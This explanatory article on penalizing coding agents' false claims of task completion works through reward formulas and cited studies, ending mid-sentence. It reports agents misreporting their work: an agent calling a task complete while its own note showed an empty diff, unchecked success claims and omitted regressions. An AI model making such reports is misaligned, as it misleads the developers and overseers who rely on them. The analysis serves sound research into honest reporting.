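# Asymmetric penalties for falsely claiming a task is complete

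## What a false completion claim is and how training rewards it

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project through tools. It reads and edits files, runs commands, and looks at the output. When it stops, it writes a report for whoever set the task. Suppose an agent has written a fix for a bug and is 90% sure that it works. Running the test suite would show whether it does, but the suite is slow and uses computing power.

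The agent has four options:

- It can claim success without running the tests: "the bug is fixed."
- It can run the tests and report what they show.
- It can skip the tests and admit that the job is unfinished, so that the developer keeps the task open.
- It can write something vague, such as "I've made some changes that should help here", which commits it to very little.

A completion claim is a statement at the end of the work that the task is done. If the work has failed or is unfinished, the statement is a false success claim, whether or not the agent knows it. In the example, an agent that claims completion immediately makes a false success claim one time in ten. A company that trains such an agent can discourage these claims by subtracting a penalty for each one. The penalty is asymmetric if it is larger than the reward for a true claim.

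The report matters because it is often the only thing anyone reads. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies real conversations between developers and agents, and includes a case close to the example above. A user was getting errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls meant to create them and told the user that the tables would now exist, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. Only then did the agent inspect its routine and find that the routine discarded every piece of SQL because each began with a comment. The agent had made a real edit but a false claim about its result, which left the user to do the checking. In a separate sample of 435 reports, Yang and colleagues found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

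### Three faults, and which of them a penalty reaches

An agent can state something it knows is false, state something it never checked, or write only true sentences but leave a gap unmentioned. A penalty on false success claims affects each of these differently.

Clear cases of knowingly false claims are hard to find, since a model seldom writes down that it is about to mislead someone. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception in agents, includes one such case, from a task built to induce deception. The agent first printed a note to itself: "The implementation is not complete: the workspace diff is empty". It then wrote a report that called the task complete and ready for release. A penalty directly discourages this kind of claim, because the agent already knows that the work has failed and is uncertain only about whether the grader will notice.

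In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both development cases, but it had never run that version. The program may still have worked. An unchecked claim that turns out to be true earns the full reward, and a penalty on false claims applies only when the claim turns out to be false. An agent that is 90% sure is wrong one time in ten, so the size of the penalty matters most for unchecked claims.

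A grader that penalizes false statements will mostly miss omissions. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files and recorded which files they opened. They sorted the incomplete reviews by whether the final response falsely claimed the review was complete, admitted the gap, or didn't mention it. A response that doesn't mention the gap contains no false sentence, so a grader can penalize it only by counting silence as a claim, as Smyth and colleagues do when they class both overclaims and omissions as "misleading". In one report in *AgentSWE*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote that two tasks had stayed at zero in every round, although its own record gave one of them scores of 36 and 22. It also left out four regressions that it had recorded. A grader that compares statements with the record would catch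 the false claim about the scores but miss the omitted regressions.

A grader can identify a false success claim without knowing what the agent intended. Smyth and colleagues also leave intent out of their definition of an overclaim, which is a response that the agent's own transcript contradicts. But an overclaim is not always a false success claim. For example, an agent may fix a bug but say it ran tests that it never ran. It has misreported its work, but its completion claim is true, so a penalty on false success claims does not apply.

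### Why a binary reward never pays for an admission

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make behavior that led to high rewards more likely. The grader can be a program, a set of tests or another language model.

Coding agents are usually graded by tests they cannot see. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, in which the agent's final set of code changes, or patch, earns 1 if it passes every hidden test and 0 otherwise. This binary reward depends only on the patch, so two attempts that end in the same broken patch both score 0, even if one agent wrote "done" and the other wrote "I could not get this to work". *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) points to the same limitation in tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks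 whose grader inspects the final state of a database. An agent scores 0 whether it announces a refund it never issued or says it cannot issue the refund and hands the customer to a person.

Suppose, in the running example, that the grader treats an admission as declining the task and that the agent has no budget left to repair the fix if the tests fail.

- Claiming at once earns 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.9.
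- Admitting earns 0.
- Running the tests first leads to a true claim nine times in ten and an admission the tenth time. That averages 0.9 as well, less the cost of the tests. If the cost is worth 0.05, the total is 0.85.

Claiming completion without checking earns a higher average reward than the admission, even at low confidence. At 5% confidence, the claim averages 0.05 and the admission gets 0. The vague report earns as much as the claim if the grader scores the patch behind it. An admission with the patch attached also earns as much if the grader ignores the wording, but then honesty has no effect on the reward.

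Agents trained this way still run tests, because a failed test often shows them what to fix. If the agent in the example could fix half of its failures, checking would raise its average reward from 0.9 to 0.95, ignoring the effort of checking. That gain comes entirely from better patches, and a binary reward still gives the agent no reason to report the failures it can't fix.

If the grader is a language model that reads the agent's report, a false claim can raise the training reward. Advani found that language model judges rated an attempt 0.27 to 0.36 points more "completed" when it contained confident assertions, regardless of what had happened.

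### What changes with three levels of reward

Many of the experiments on honest reporting use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model makes several attempts at the same task. Training subtracts the group's average reward, the baseline, from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage, which depends only on how its reward compares with the others in the group. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

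A ternary reward has three levels: success at the top, an admission or abstention in the middle, and an error at the bottom. (Abstention means declining to answer or to claim a result, for example by saying "I don't know".) Take a group of four attempts in which the agent truthfully claims success once, falsely claims it once and admits failure twice:

| Attempt | Binary reward | Advantage | Ternary reward | Advantage |
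|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success claim | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.41 |
| False success claim | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −1.41 |
| Admission (each of two) | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |

Under the binary reward, training discourages the honest failures exactly as much as the false claim. On a task that the agent never solves, it discourages neither. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* that a group in which every attempt fails has identical rewards and therefore zero advantages. The binary reward thus carries no information about how the agent reported its failure on hard tasks, where an admission would be most useful.

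*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares two responses to a factual question, an abstention and a fabrication. A binary reward scores them the same. A ternary reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a fabrication, so training favours abstaining over fabricating. When the researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the binary reward quickly drove abstentions to almost nothing, while the ternary reward preserved a meaningful share of them. The model was answering questions and had no software to test, so the result is better evidence for the mechanism than for how an agent would behave.

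The middle level can also teach models to abstain too often. In every group with no correct answer, an abstention earns a higher reward than an error, and *KARL* (2026) describes models that collapse into abstaining under the fixed +1, 0 and −1 scheme. Once every attempt in a group is an abstention, the rewards are identical again and learning stops.

### Grading that rewards guessing

The best-known statement of the general problem is in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which is about language models that make up facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students taking an exam that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or a blank. They prove that under such grading abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes. An abstention always scores 0, while at least one possible answer has some chance of scoring 1, so its expected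 score is above 0.

They then looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. One is SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents, which gives a wrong patch the same score as an honest "I am not sure." The exception was WildBench, where a language model rates replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" may score 3 or 4 under the rubric, below the 5 or 6 for a fair answer with factual errors.

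Developers choose models and methods by their benchmark scores, so the incentive affects the finished product even though benchmarks are not training rewards. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web summary of the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks higher by two percentage points. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

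Kalai and colleagues propose putting the penalty in the question itself. The instructions would tell the model how many points a mistake loses, and to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated target. The penalty is 1 point for a 50% target, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2 for the 75% target.) They want these instructions in established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, because they argue that another specialised honesty test would change little while the main leaderboards still reward guesses. Stating the penalty also lets a single model adjust to the stakes and do well under every scoring rule. With a hidden penalty, a cautious model would win under some rules and a bold one under others, so nobody could say which is better.

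*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version published in *Nature*, adds that penalizing errors and giving credit for abstaining can create the same incentive. Deducting 3 points for a mistake creates the same incentive as deducting nothing and giving 0.75 points for an abstention. The paper also reports a test of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered the SimpleQA questions directly, then again with a safeguard that produced two independent answers and abstained if they disagreed. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered the score, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would drop it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty tested, including zero, where the models used the second answer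 to choose the better of the two.

The models did abstain more as the stated penalty rose, though not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard and would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Telling a model the penalty for an error evidently does not make it a good judge of its own confidence. Because the test used finished models, it does not show whether training with that penalty would work better.

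Agents differ from exam-takers in two ways. First, their work is often partly right, and Kalai and colleagues concede that sorting responses into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is a "false trichotomy". Second, and more importantly, a student in a closed-book exam can only answer or leave a blank, while a coding agent can run the test suite to find out whether its work is correct. A penalty that stops the agent from claiming success on a guess might lead it to run the tests, or only to report failure on work that was probably fine. How large must the penalty for a false success claim be, relative to the reward for a true one, before checking is worth the effort?

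## How large the penalty must be when grading is accurate

The penalty is large enough when the agent would lose more from the false claims that checking prevents than from checking itself. The required size depends mainly on how confident the agent already is that its work is right. In the simplest case, the tests always show whether the work is right, and the grader recognizes every false claim of success. Real tests miss bugs and real graders miss false claims, which changes the figures, but most of the reasoning still applies.

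Four quantities matter, all in units where a true success claim earns 1:

- Prior confidence, p, is the probability, before any check, that the work is right.
- The checking cost, c, is what the check costs the agent. It can be an explicit charge for computing time, or an indirect cost, because an agent with a limited budget has fewer steps left for other work.
- The penalty, λ, is what the grader subtracts for a false success claim.
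- The admission credit, a, is the reward for an honest admission. It lies between 0 and 1.

### What each option pays

An agent that claims success without checking earns 1 with probability p and loses λ otherwise, so its average reward is p − (1 − p)λ.

An agent that checks and then reports truthfully also earns 1 with probability p. If the work is wrong, the agent finds out and admits the failure, which earns a. Checking subtracts c from the reward in both cases, so the average reward is p + (1 − p)a − c.

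An agent that admits failure without checking earns *a* even if its work was right, because the grader treats the admission as declining the task.

When the work is right, claiming and checking earn the same apart from the cost of the check. When the work is wrong, checking replaces a loss of λ with a gain of a, an improvement of λ + a. The work is wrong with probability 1 − p, so checking beats claiming when

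(1 − p)(λ + a) > c, which is the same as λ > c/(1 − p) − a.

Checking and unchecked admission both earn a when the work is wrong. When it is right, an agent that has checked can claim success and earn 1 instead of a. Checking therefore beats unchecked admission when

p(1 − a) > c.

In the running example, the agent is 90% confident that the task is complete, running the tests reduces its reward by 0.05, and admitting that the task is incomplete earns nothing. The agent's average reward is 0.85 if it runs the tests and 0.9 if it claims completion without running them. A penalty of 0.5 for a false claim lowers the second average to 0.85, and with any larger penalty the agent does better by running the tests. The penalty therefore does not have to be asymmetric here, since anything above half the reward for a true claim is enough.

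The calculation assumes that an agent that finds a failure will admit it. With a perfect grader, an admission earns the credit a and a knowingly false claim earns −λ, so any penalty or credit above zero, however small, makes admitting the better choice. Getting an agent to check whether its work has failed takes a much larger penalty or credit, because λ + a must then exceed c/(1 − p).

### Why the most confident agents need the largest penalty

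With a checking cost of 0.05, the penalty must exceed these values before checking beats claiming:

| Prior confidence | Checks per failure found | Penalty with no admission credit | Penalty with a credit of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 | none needed |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 5 | 4.7 |

Each check deducts 0.05 from the agent's reward but prevents a false claim only when the work is wrong. An agent that is 99% sure its work is correct has to run the tests a hundred times, on average, to find one failure. Those runs deduct 5 in total, so the penalty for a false claim must be at least 5 to make checking worthwhile. An agent that is only 50% sure finds a failure every two runs on average, so a penalty of 0.1 is enough.

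Admission credit reduces the required penalty one for one. At 90% confidence, a credit of 0.3 cuts the penalty from 0.5 to 0.2, but at 99% it only cuts it from 5 to 4.7. For very confident agents, making the tests less burdensome works better than admission credit. If the burden of running them falls from 0.05 to 0.01, the penalty at 99% falls from 5 to 1.

A developer usually sets one penalty for many tasks, and the agent's confidence varies between them. The inequality then implies that the agent claims completion without checking only when its probability of failure is below a cutoff of c/(λ + a). With c = 0.05 and a = 0, the cutoff is 5% for a penalty of 1 and about 0.6% for a penalty of 9. If the agent's confidence is accurate, the share of its unchecked claims that are false will not exceed the cutoff. To keep that share below 1% in this example, a developer would need a penalty of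 at least 5.

A confident agent is sometimes right to skip the check. If a false claim does the user about as much harm as one success does good, running the tests a hundred times to prevent one false claim wastes effort. The penalty should roughly reflect the harm, which differs between tasks. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has stored a shipping address for sixty days. The agent can reasonably use the address unchecked for routine documents but should confirm it before shipping something valuable, even though its confidence in the address is the same in both cases.

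Wang and colleagues built a gate, a program that approves an agent's actions or first checks the facts behind them, and had it make this trade-off explicitly. When they changed only the loss from an error, keeping the actions and evidence fixed, the gate checked 0% of the low-loss cases, 16% of the medium-loss cases and 63% of the high-loss cases. Because they programmed the gate to make this trade-off, the result is weak evidence about whether a model would learn it from rewards.

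### What overconfidence does

The agent can act only on its estimate of p, which may be wrong. Suppose that 20% of an agent's patches work but it is 99% sure of each one. A developer who puts the true success rate into the formula gets a required penalty of about 0.06. Using the agent's confidence instead gives 5, eighty times as much. If the agent is completely certain, no penalty is large enough.

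Coding agents do make errors of this kind. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three frontier models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems. A second copy of the same model then read each patch and estimated the probability that it was correct. This copy could look through the code but could not run the tests, so its estimate is close to what p stands for here. The last two columns apply the formula with a checking cost of 0.05 and no admission credit:

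| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Penalty needed at the estimate | Penalty needed at the actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.13 | 0.07 |

At the average estimates, overconfidence only doubles or triples a small required penalty. Extreme estimates are a bigger problem, because many of Gemini's were close to 100% and only about 20% of those patches worked. Kaddour and colleagues reduced overconfidence by asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs instead of asking whether the patch was correct. The share of failed patches that the copy rated at 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%.

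Agents may falsely report success partly because they get clear feedback about some errors and none about others. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that wrote code to carry out tasks in business software. A malformed request produced an error message, but a bad business decision produced none. In one case the agent assumed, with no evidence, that damaged LED boards belonged in a fridge, and the code ran without an error. The agent almost always reported success, whatever the quality of the result.

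An agent can also be overconfident and still report lower confidence in the results that are more likely to be wrong. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on research questions that required long web searches. The models' average confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, but only about 31% of the attempts succeeded. Yet when a successful attempt was compared with a failed one, both chosen at random, the successful one had the higher final confidence about 85% of the time. The corresponding figures for the patch reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study were 51% to 58%, barely better than chance. Li and colleagues' agents judged their own attempts after seeing all the search results, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

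When a model's confidence ranks its answers well, a simple correction can make the confidence values accurate. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) fitted a curve that converts a model's stated confidence on factual questions into its observed accuracy. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 62 percentage points to 3. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) instead trains the agent's confidence on the outcomes of its tasks. This requires no extra runs or grading, because GRPO already runs and grades several attempts at each task.

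A correction helps even when the ranking is poor. It would move every estimate close to the overall success rate, say 35%, and at that confidence a small penalty is enough to make checking worthwhile. Wang and colleagues ran their gate on both raw and corrected confidence. With the raw figures, it never checked, and it approved harmful actions in 66% of cases. With the corrected figures, it did check and approved no harmful actions, but it let only a third of all actions through.

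All this applies most directly to a finished model that weighs a penalty stated in its instructions. In training, the reward depends on the actual outcome, however sure the agent was. If only 20% of an agent's unchecked claims are true, their average reward is 0.2 − 0.8λ. Training will make these claims rarer if checked attempts have a higher average reward, so it can correct for overconfidence without anyone measuring it. But training can only reinforce behavior that sometimes occurs. If an agent is so sure of its work that it never runs the tests, training has no checked attempts to reinforce, and a penalty can only push the agent toward admissions.

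### Where a larger penalty produces admissions instead of checks

Checking beats unchecked admission only if p(1 − a) > c. This condition does not contain λ, so no penalty will make checking worthwhile when c exceeds p(1 − a).

Suppose an agent has written a script to move a company's data to a new system and is 40% sure that it works. The only reliable check is a full trial run, which lowers the agent's reward by 0.5. The agent earns nothing for admitting that the task may not be complete.

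| Penalty | Claim | Check | Admit without checking | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 | Claim |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | Claim |
| 1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | Admit |
| 10 | −5.6 | −0.1 | 0 | Admit |

Once the penalty passes two thirds, the agent switches from claiming to admitting, and larger penalties don't change its choice. The false claims disappear, but the agent now gives up on work that is right 40% of the time, and somebody else has to do the trial run.

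A generous admission credit can have the same effect even when checking reduces the agent's net reward only slightly. In the running example, the agent is 90% confident in its fix, and running the tests reduces its net reward by 0.05. Suppose an admission earns 0.95. Confirming that the fix works would then gain the agent only 0.05, nine times in ten, for an expected gain of 0.045. That is less than the 0.05 it loses by running the tests, so the agent reports failure on a fix that probably works. A credit of 0.3 is far too low to cause this, since the tests would have to reduce the net reward by 0.63 before the agent skipped them and admitted failure.

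Together, the two conditions make checking the best option when p lies between c/(1 − a) and 1 − c/(λ + a). With a cost of 0.05, a penalty of 1 and no credit, this range is 5%–95%. If the cost rises to 0.4, the range shrinks to 40%–60%, and at 0.5 it vanishes. A larger penalty raises the upper end of the range but does not change the lower end.

Wang and colleagues prove an equivalent result for an agent that can act, verify or abstain. If the verifier is perfect and its cost is low enough (c < p(1 − a) in the notation used here), verifying stays the best choice however large the penalty for an error. If the cost is too high, verifying is never strictly better than acting or abstaining. They also show that when the verifier makes mistakes, the agent always abstains once the penalty for an error is large enough.

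### When the agent can fix what it finds

So far, an agent that finds a failure could only admit it, but usually it can also try to fix it. Let V be the agent's expected net reward after it finds a failure. If it can fix 65% of its failures, each attempt lowers its net reward by 0.05, and an admission earns nothing, then V is 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.6. V is never less than a, because the agent can always admit the failure instead.

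V takes the place of a in the average for checking, which becomes p + (1 − p)V − c. Checking now beats claiming when

(1 − p)(λ + V) > c.

With p = 0.9, V = 0.6 and c = 0.05, the left side is 0.06 even if the penalty is zero. Checking then averages 0.91 and claiming averages 0.90, so the agent does slightly better by running the tests. With no penalty, that advantage disappears once confidence passes about 92%. At 99%, the prospect of repair lowers the required penalty only from 5 to 4.4.

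Repair makes a bigger difference to the data migration. With V = 0.6, the trial run has an average payoff of 0.26 instead of −0.1. That is better than admitting failure, and also better than claiming the task is complete if the penalty exceeds about 0.23.

Ding and colleagues study a problem in which the only reason to check is to fix a mistake. A prize is in one of several boxes. The agent can open a box to look, which shrinks its reward by a fixed percentage, or commit to a box and end the game. A wrong choice earns 0, with no further penalty. In their analogy, looking is like writing a test for the suspected cause of a bug, and committing is like going ahead with the fix.

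Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes, the agent is 90% sure which one, and looking inside a box first shrinks the reward by 5%. Committing without looking earns 0.9 on average. Looking earns 0.95 for certain, because if the box is empty, the agent knows the prize is in the other one. This is the repair inequality with λ = 0, V = 1 and c = 0.05.

In real tasks, a failure usually reveals less about the right answer, but another attempt can still be worthwhile. Li and colleagues tried a policy that restarted a research task whenever the agent's final confidence was below 90%, and told the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. Accuracy rose steadily with each additional attempt, up to the limit of ten. The threshold was an imperfect test for failure. Across their models and benchmarks, about 88% of the attempts below 90% confidence had failed, and about three quarters of all failures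 were below that threshold. Each restart also required another full search, so V was smaller than the gain in accuracy suggests.

The company that deploys an agent faces a similar calculation when it decides whether to add a verification step. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) calculates the value of a harness, the software that surrounds a model and controls its tools and outputs, as the value of the extra successes it produces, plus the losses it avoids by stopping false passes, minus its extra running cost. Setting this total to zero gives the smallest loss per false pass at which the harness is worth having. Sometimes that number is negative because the extra successes alone are worth more than the extra running cost. The repair example with no penalty is the same situation from the agent's side.

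The chance to fix failures can make checking worth the effort, but it gives the agent no reason to report the failures it can't fix. The agent has a reason to report those only if grading penalizes false claims of completion or gives some credit for admitting failure.

### Chow's rule and the value of a check

The choice between claiming and admitting, without the option to check, is an old problem in pattern recognition. A program that sorts images into classes can reject a doubtful image and leave it to a person. Under the best rule, which Chow (1970) described in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, the program accepts the most probable class if its probability is above a threshold and otherwise rejects the image. The threshold depends on the penalty for a rejection relative to the penalty for an error. In a worked example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive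 Classification* (2020), the penalty for a rejection is 0.2 times the penalty for an error, so the program should answer only when the most probable class has a probability above 80%.

For an agent that can't check, claiming beats admitting when p − (1 − p)λ > a. Rearranged, this gives Chow's threshold in the units used here:

p > (λ + a)/(1 + λ).

When an admission earns no credit, the threshold is λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 80% for a penalty of 4 and 90% for a penalty of 9. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) derives the same threshold for models trained with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for an error. The penalties Kalai and colleagues attach to their confidence targets follow from the same formula.

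Checking its work helps an agent most when its confidence is at Chow's threshold, where claiming success and admitting failure have the same expected score. With a penalty of 1 for a false claim and no credit for admitting failure, that threshold is 50%, so an agent that can't check claims success above 50% confidence and admits failure below it. If the agent can run tests, and doing so lowers its score by 0.05, it should claim success without testing only above 95%, admit failure without testing only below 5%, and run the tests everywhere in between.

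Whether a large penalty makes an agent too timid depends largely on how much effort a check takes. Raising the penalty from 1 to 9 moves Chow's threshold from 50% to 90%, so an agent that can't check gives up on a great deal of work that was probably right. For an agent with easy tests, the same increase only raises the confidence above which it skips the check, from 95% to 99.4%. It admits failure without checking no more often than before.

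Penalties and credits also stop being interchangeable when an agent can test its work. Kalai and colleagues treat a deduction of 3 points for an error and a credit of 0.75 for an abstention as equivalent, and both put Chow's threshold at 75%. But if the agent loses 0.05 points for running tests, checking is the best option between 5% and 98% confidence under the deduction, and only between 20% and 93% under the credit. A true claim scores 4 points more than a false one under the deduction but only 1 point more under the credit, so the loss from testing is four times as large relative to that difference under the credit. A developer who wants more checking, and not just more caution, should prefer the deduction.

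*Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of image classification, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. A developer could likewise set a higher penalty for kinds of work where an agent is known to be overconfident.

Mohamadi and colleagues raise a different limitation. A confidence threshold suits a model that already has a candidate answer and can judge it well, but the model often has to decide earlier whether to keep searching, verify what it has, or guess. Its confidence at that point depends partly on how much work it has already done.

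In decision theory, the value of information is the average gain from learning something before deciding. A perfect check is worth (1 − p)(λ + a) to an agent that would otherwise claim success, because it can catch a failure, and p(1 − a) to one that would otherwise admit failure, because it can show that the work is right. The value at any level of confidence is the smaller of the two, and the agent should check when that exceeds c. With a penalty of 1 and no credit for admitting failure, a check is worth 0.5 at 50% confidence, 0.1 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%.

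Information has value only if it can change what the decision-maker does. Wang and colleagues show what goes wrong when a planner ignores this and scores each check by how much it should reduce the expected loss from an action already chosen. That reduction is zero on average, because running a test doesn't make the code any more likely to be right, so the planner never checks anything. Similarly, if a coding agent has no budget left for repairs and will write "done" whatever the tests show, it loses c by running them and gains nothing. A penalty makes the tests worth running only because it gives the agent a reason to write something else when they fail.

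## How grading errors and weak checks change the penalty

A grader that misses a false success claim rewards it in full. Let d, the detection rate, be the probability that the grader detects a false claim. If the hidden tests for the bug fix cover half of the ways it can fail, d is about 0.5, and a false claim gets a reward of 1 about half the time and a penalty of λ the rest of the time. For any d, the average reward for a false claim is (1 − d) − dλ.

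Any penalty above zero gives an agent a reason to admit a failure it has found, provided the grading is accurate. But if the grader misses half of such failures and the penalty is small, falsely claiming completion still has a higher expected reward than admitting the failure.

### Admitting a failure takes one penalty and looking for it takes a larger one

An agent that knows its work has failed can admit it and earn a, or claim success and earn (1 − d) − dλ on average. Admitting is better when

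λ > (1 − d − a)/d.

This is the admission threshold. An agent that has not checked has more to gain from a claim, because the claim is probably true. Claiming averages p + (1 − p)(1 − d − dλ), and checking followed by a truthful report averages p + (1 − p)a − c. Checking is better when

λ > [c/(1 − p) + (1 − d) − a]/d.

This is the checking threshold. With a checking cost of 0.05 and no admission credit, the penalty must exceed these values:

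| Detection rate | To admit a known failure | To check at 90% confidence | To check at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 14 | 59 |

A penalty can therefore be large enough to make an agent admit the failures it knows about but too small to make it check for others. With a detection rate of 0.1 and a penalty of 10, a knowingly false claim scores −0.1 on average, so the agent admits any failure it has seen. But if it is 90% confident that the work is complete and has not run the tests, claiming completion averages 0.89 and checking first averages 0.85. The agent therefore skips the tests, and one in ten of these claims is false. A developer who tested the agent's honesty only on work it knew was broken would miss these false claims.

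The gap between the two thresholds is c/[(1 − p)d]. It is widest when the agent is confident and the grader is poor, and it is zero only if checking uses no resources.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives the admission threshold for a language model that proposes actions and may misreport whether they comply with the rules. Honest reporting is optimal when d(G + L) ≥ G + C, where d is the detection probability, G is the gain from misreporting, L is the loss if caught, and C is any difference in the cost of writing the two reports. If G = 1 and the writing costs are equal, the loss must be at least (1 − d)/d, which is the admission threshold with no credit. The paper has no counterpart to the checking threshold because the language model already knows whether its action complies.

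Admission credit lowers both thresholds by a/d, so it has a larger effect when detection is poor. At a detection rate of 0.1, a credit of 0.3 cuts the admission threshold from 9 to 6 and the checking threshold from 14 to 11. Law enforcement uses a similar device. In *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of sanctions, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) explain that an offender will report a violation if the fine for doing so is slightly below the expected fine for staying silent. Likewise, an agent will admit failure if the credit is slightly above what a false claim would earn on average, which is 0.4 with a penalty of 5 and a detection rate of 0.1. To make the 90% confident agent check, the credit would have to exceed 0.9.

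The chance to repair failures can reverse the order of the thresholds. Suppose the agent can fix 65% of the failures it finds, each repair attempt lowers its reward by 0.05, the detection rate is 0.1, and the penalty is 8. Running the tests averages about 0.914 and claiming success immediately averages 0.910, so the agent runs the tests and fixes what it can. It then claims success on the failures it could not fix, because a false claim still averages 0.1 and admitting failure earns 0. An increase in test runs alone therefore doesn't show that the reports have become honest.

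### Why penalizing only knowing falsehoods rewards not looking

Penalizing an agent for an honest mistake may seem unfair. A developer could instead apply the penalty only when the agent's own record shows that it knew the task was incomplete, for instance because a test had failed just before it wrote "done". A false claim that the agent hadn't checked would then score 0.

That rule never penalizes an unchecked claim, so the 90% confident agent still does better by claiming (0.9) than by checking (0.85), however large the penalty is. Checking would be worthwhile only if the admission credit were above 0.5.

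A grader that misses failures makes this worse. If it misses half of them, an unchecked claim about failed work still earns 0.5 on average. Once the agent has run the tests and seen the failure, the same claim would be knowingly false, and with a large penalty its best remaining option is to admit the failure and earn nothing. Running the tests therefore loses the agent 0.5 one time in ten, or 0.05 on average. Running them already takes 0.05 off its score, so the rule doubles the expected loss from checking.

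Economists have studied the same problem in product safety. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. If firms must disclose whatever they learn, fewer of them pay to find out, because they can't keep quiet about a bad result. The disclosure rule makes no difference under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm its product causes whether or not it knew of the danger. Buyers then get compensation in any case, so they have no use for the information. A penalty on every false success claim resembles strict liability in that ignorance doesn't protect the agent.

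Do language models actually avoid information because of the duties it would create? Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, found little sign of it. Four models had to decide whether to launch a system, in settings such as healthcare or fraud detection, and could first inspect evidence about its safety. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150 and a cancelled one earned 0. In a subset of 50 scenarios, Tafveez varied the price of inspecting and what a bad finding would oblige the model to do:

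| Condition | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no duty to fix problems | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 60 points, no duty | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |
| Free, duty to fix, launch may be delayed or cancelled | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |
| Free, duty to fix, no threat of cancellation | 100% | 86% | 100% | 96% |

The figures are the shares of runs in which the model inspected the evidence. The price had the largest effect. The duty deterred mainly o3, and mostly when combined with a threat to the launch. In the main benchmark, none of the models' stated reasons for skipping the evidence amounted to deliberate ignorance, but Tafveez also shows that such reasons often leave out what changed the models' decisions.

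These models had already been trained and were responding to payoffs in a prompt. The result doesn't show that a penalty on knowing falsehoods is safe, because training can reinforce not looking wherever that earns more reward, even if the model never reasons about it. But the result does cast doubt on the formula. With these payoffs, and if every problem led to a failed launch, an inspection would be worth 15 points when the chance of a problem is 10% and 105 points when it is 70%. Yet raising the stated chance from 10% to 70% increased inspection rates by at most 21 percentage points. The models were much less sensitive to the probability of failure than an agent that maximizes its average reward would be.

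### Wrongly flagged successes put a ceiling on the penalty

So far, raising the penalty λ has never made checking less attractive than admitting failure without checking. It can if the grader sometimes flags a true success claim as false. If this happens with probability f, a true claim earns 1 − f(1 + λ) on average, which falls as λ rises.

The checking threshold stays where it was, because the agent makes the same true claims whether or not it checks first. What changes is the comparison with an unchecked admission, which the grader never penalizes. Checking beats it only when p[1 − f(1 + λ) − a] > c, or

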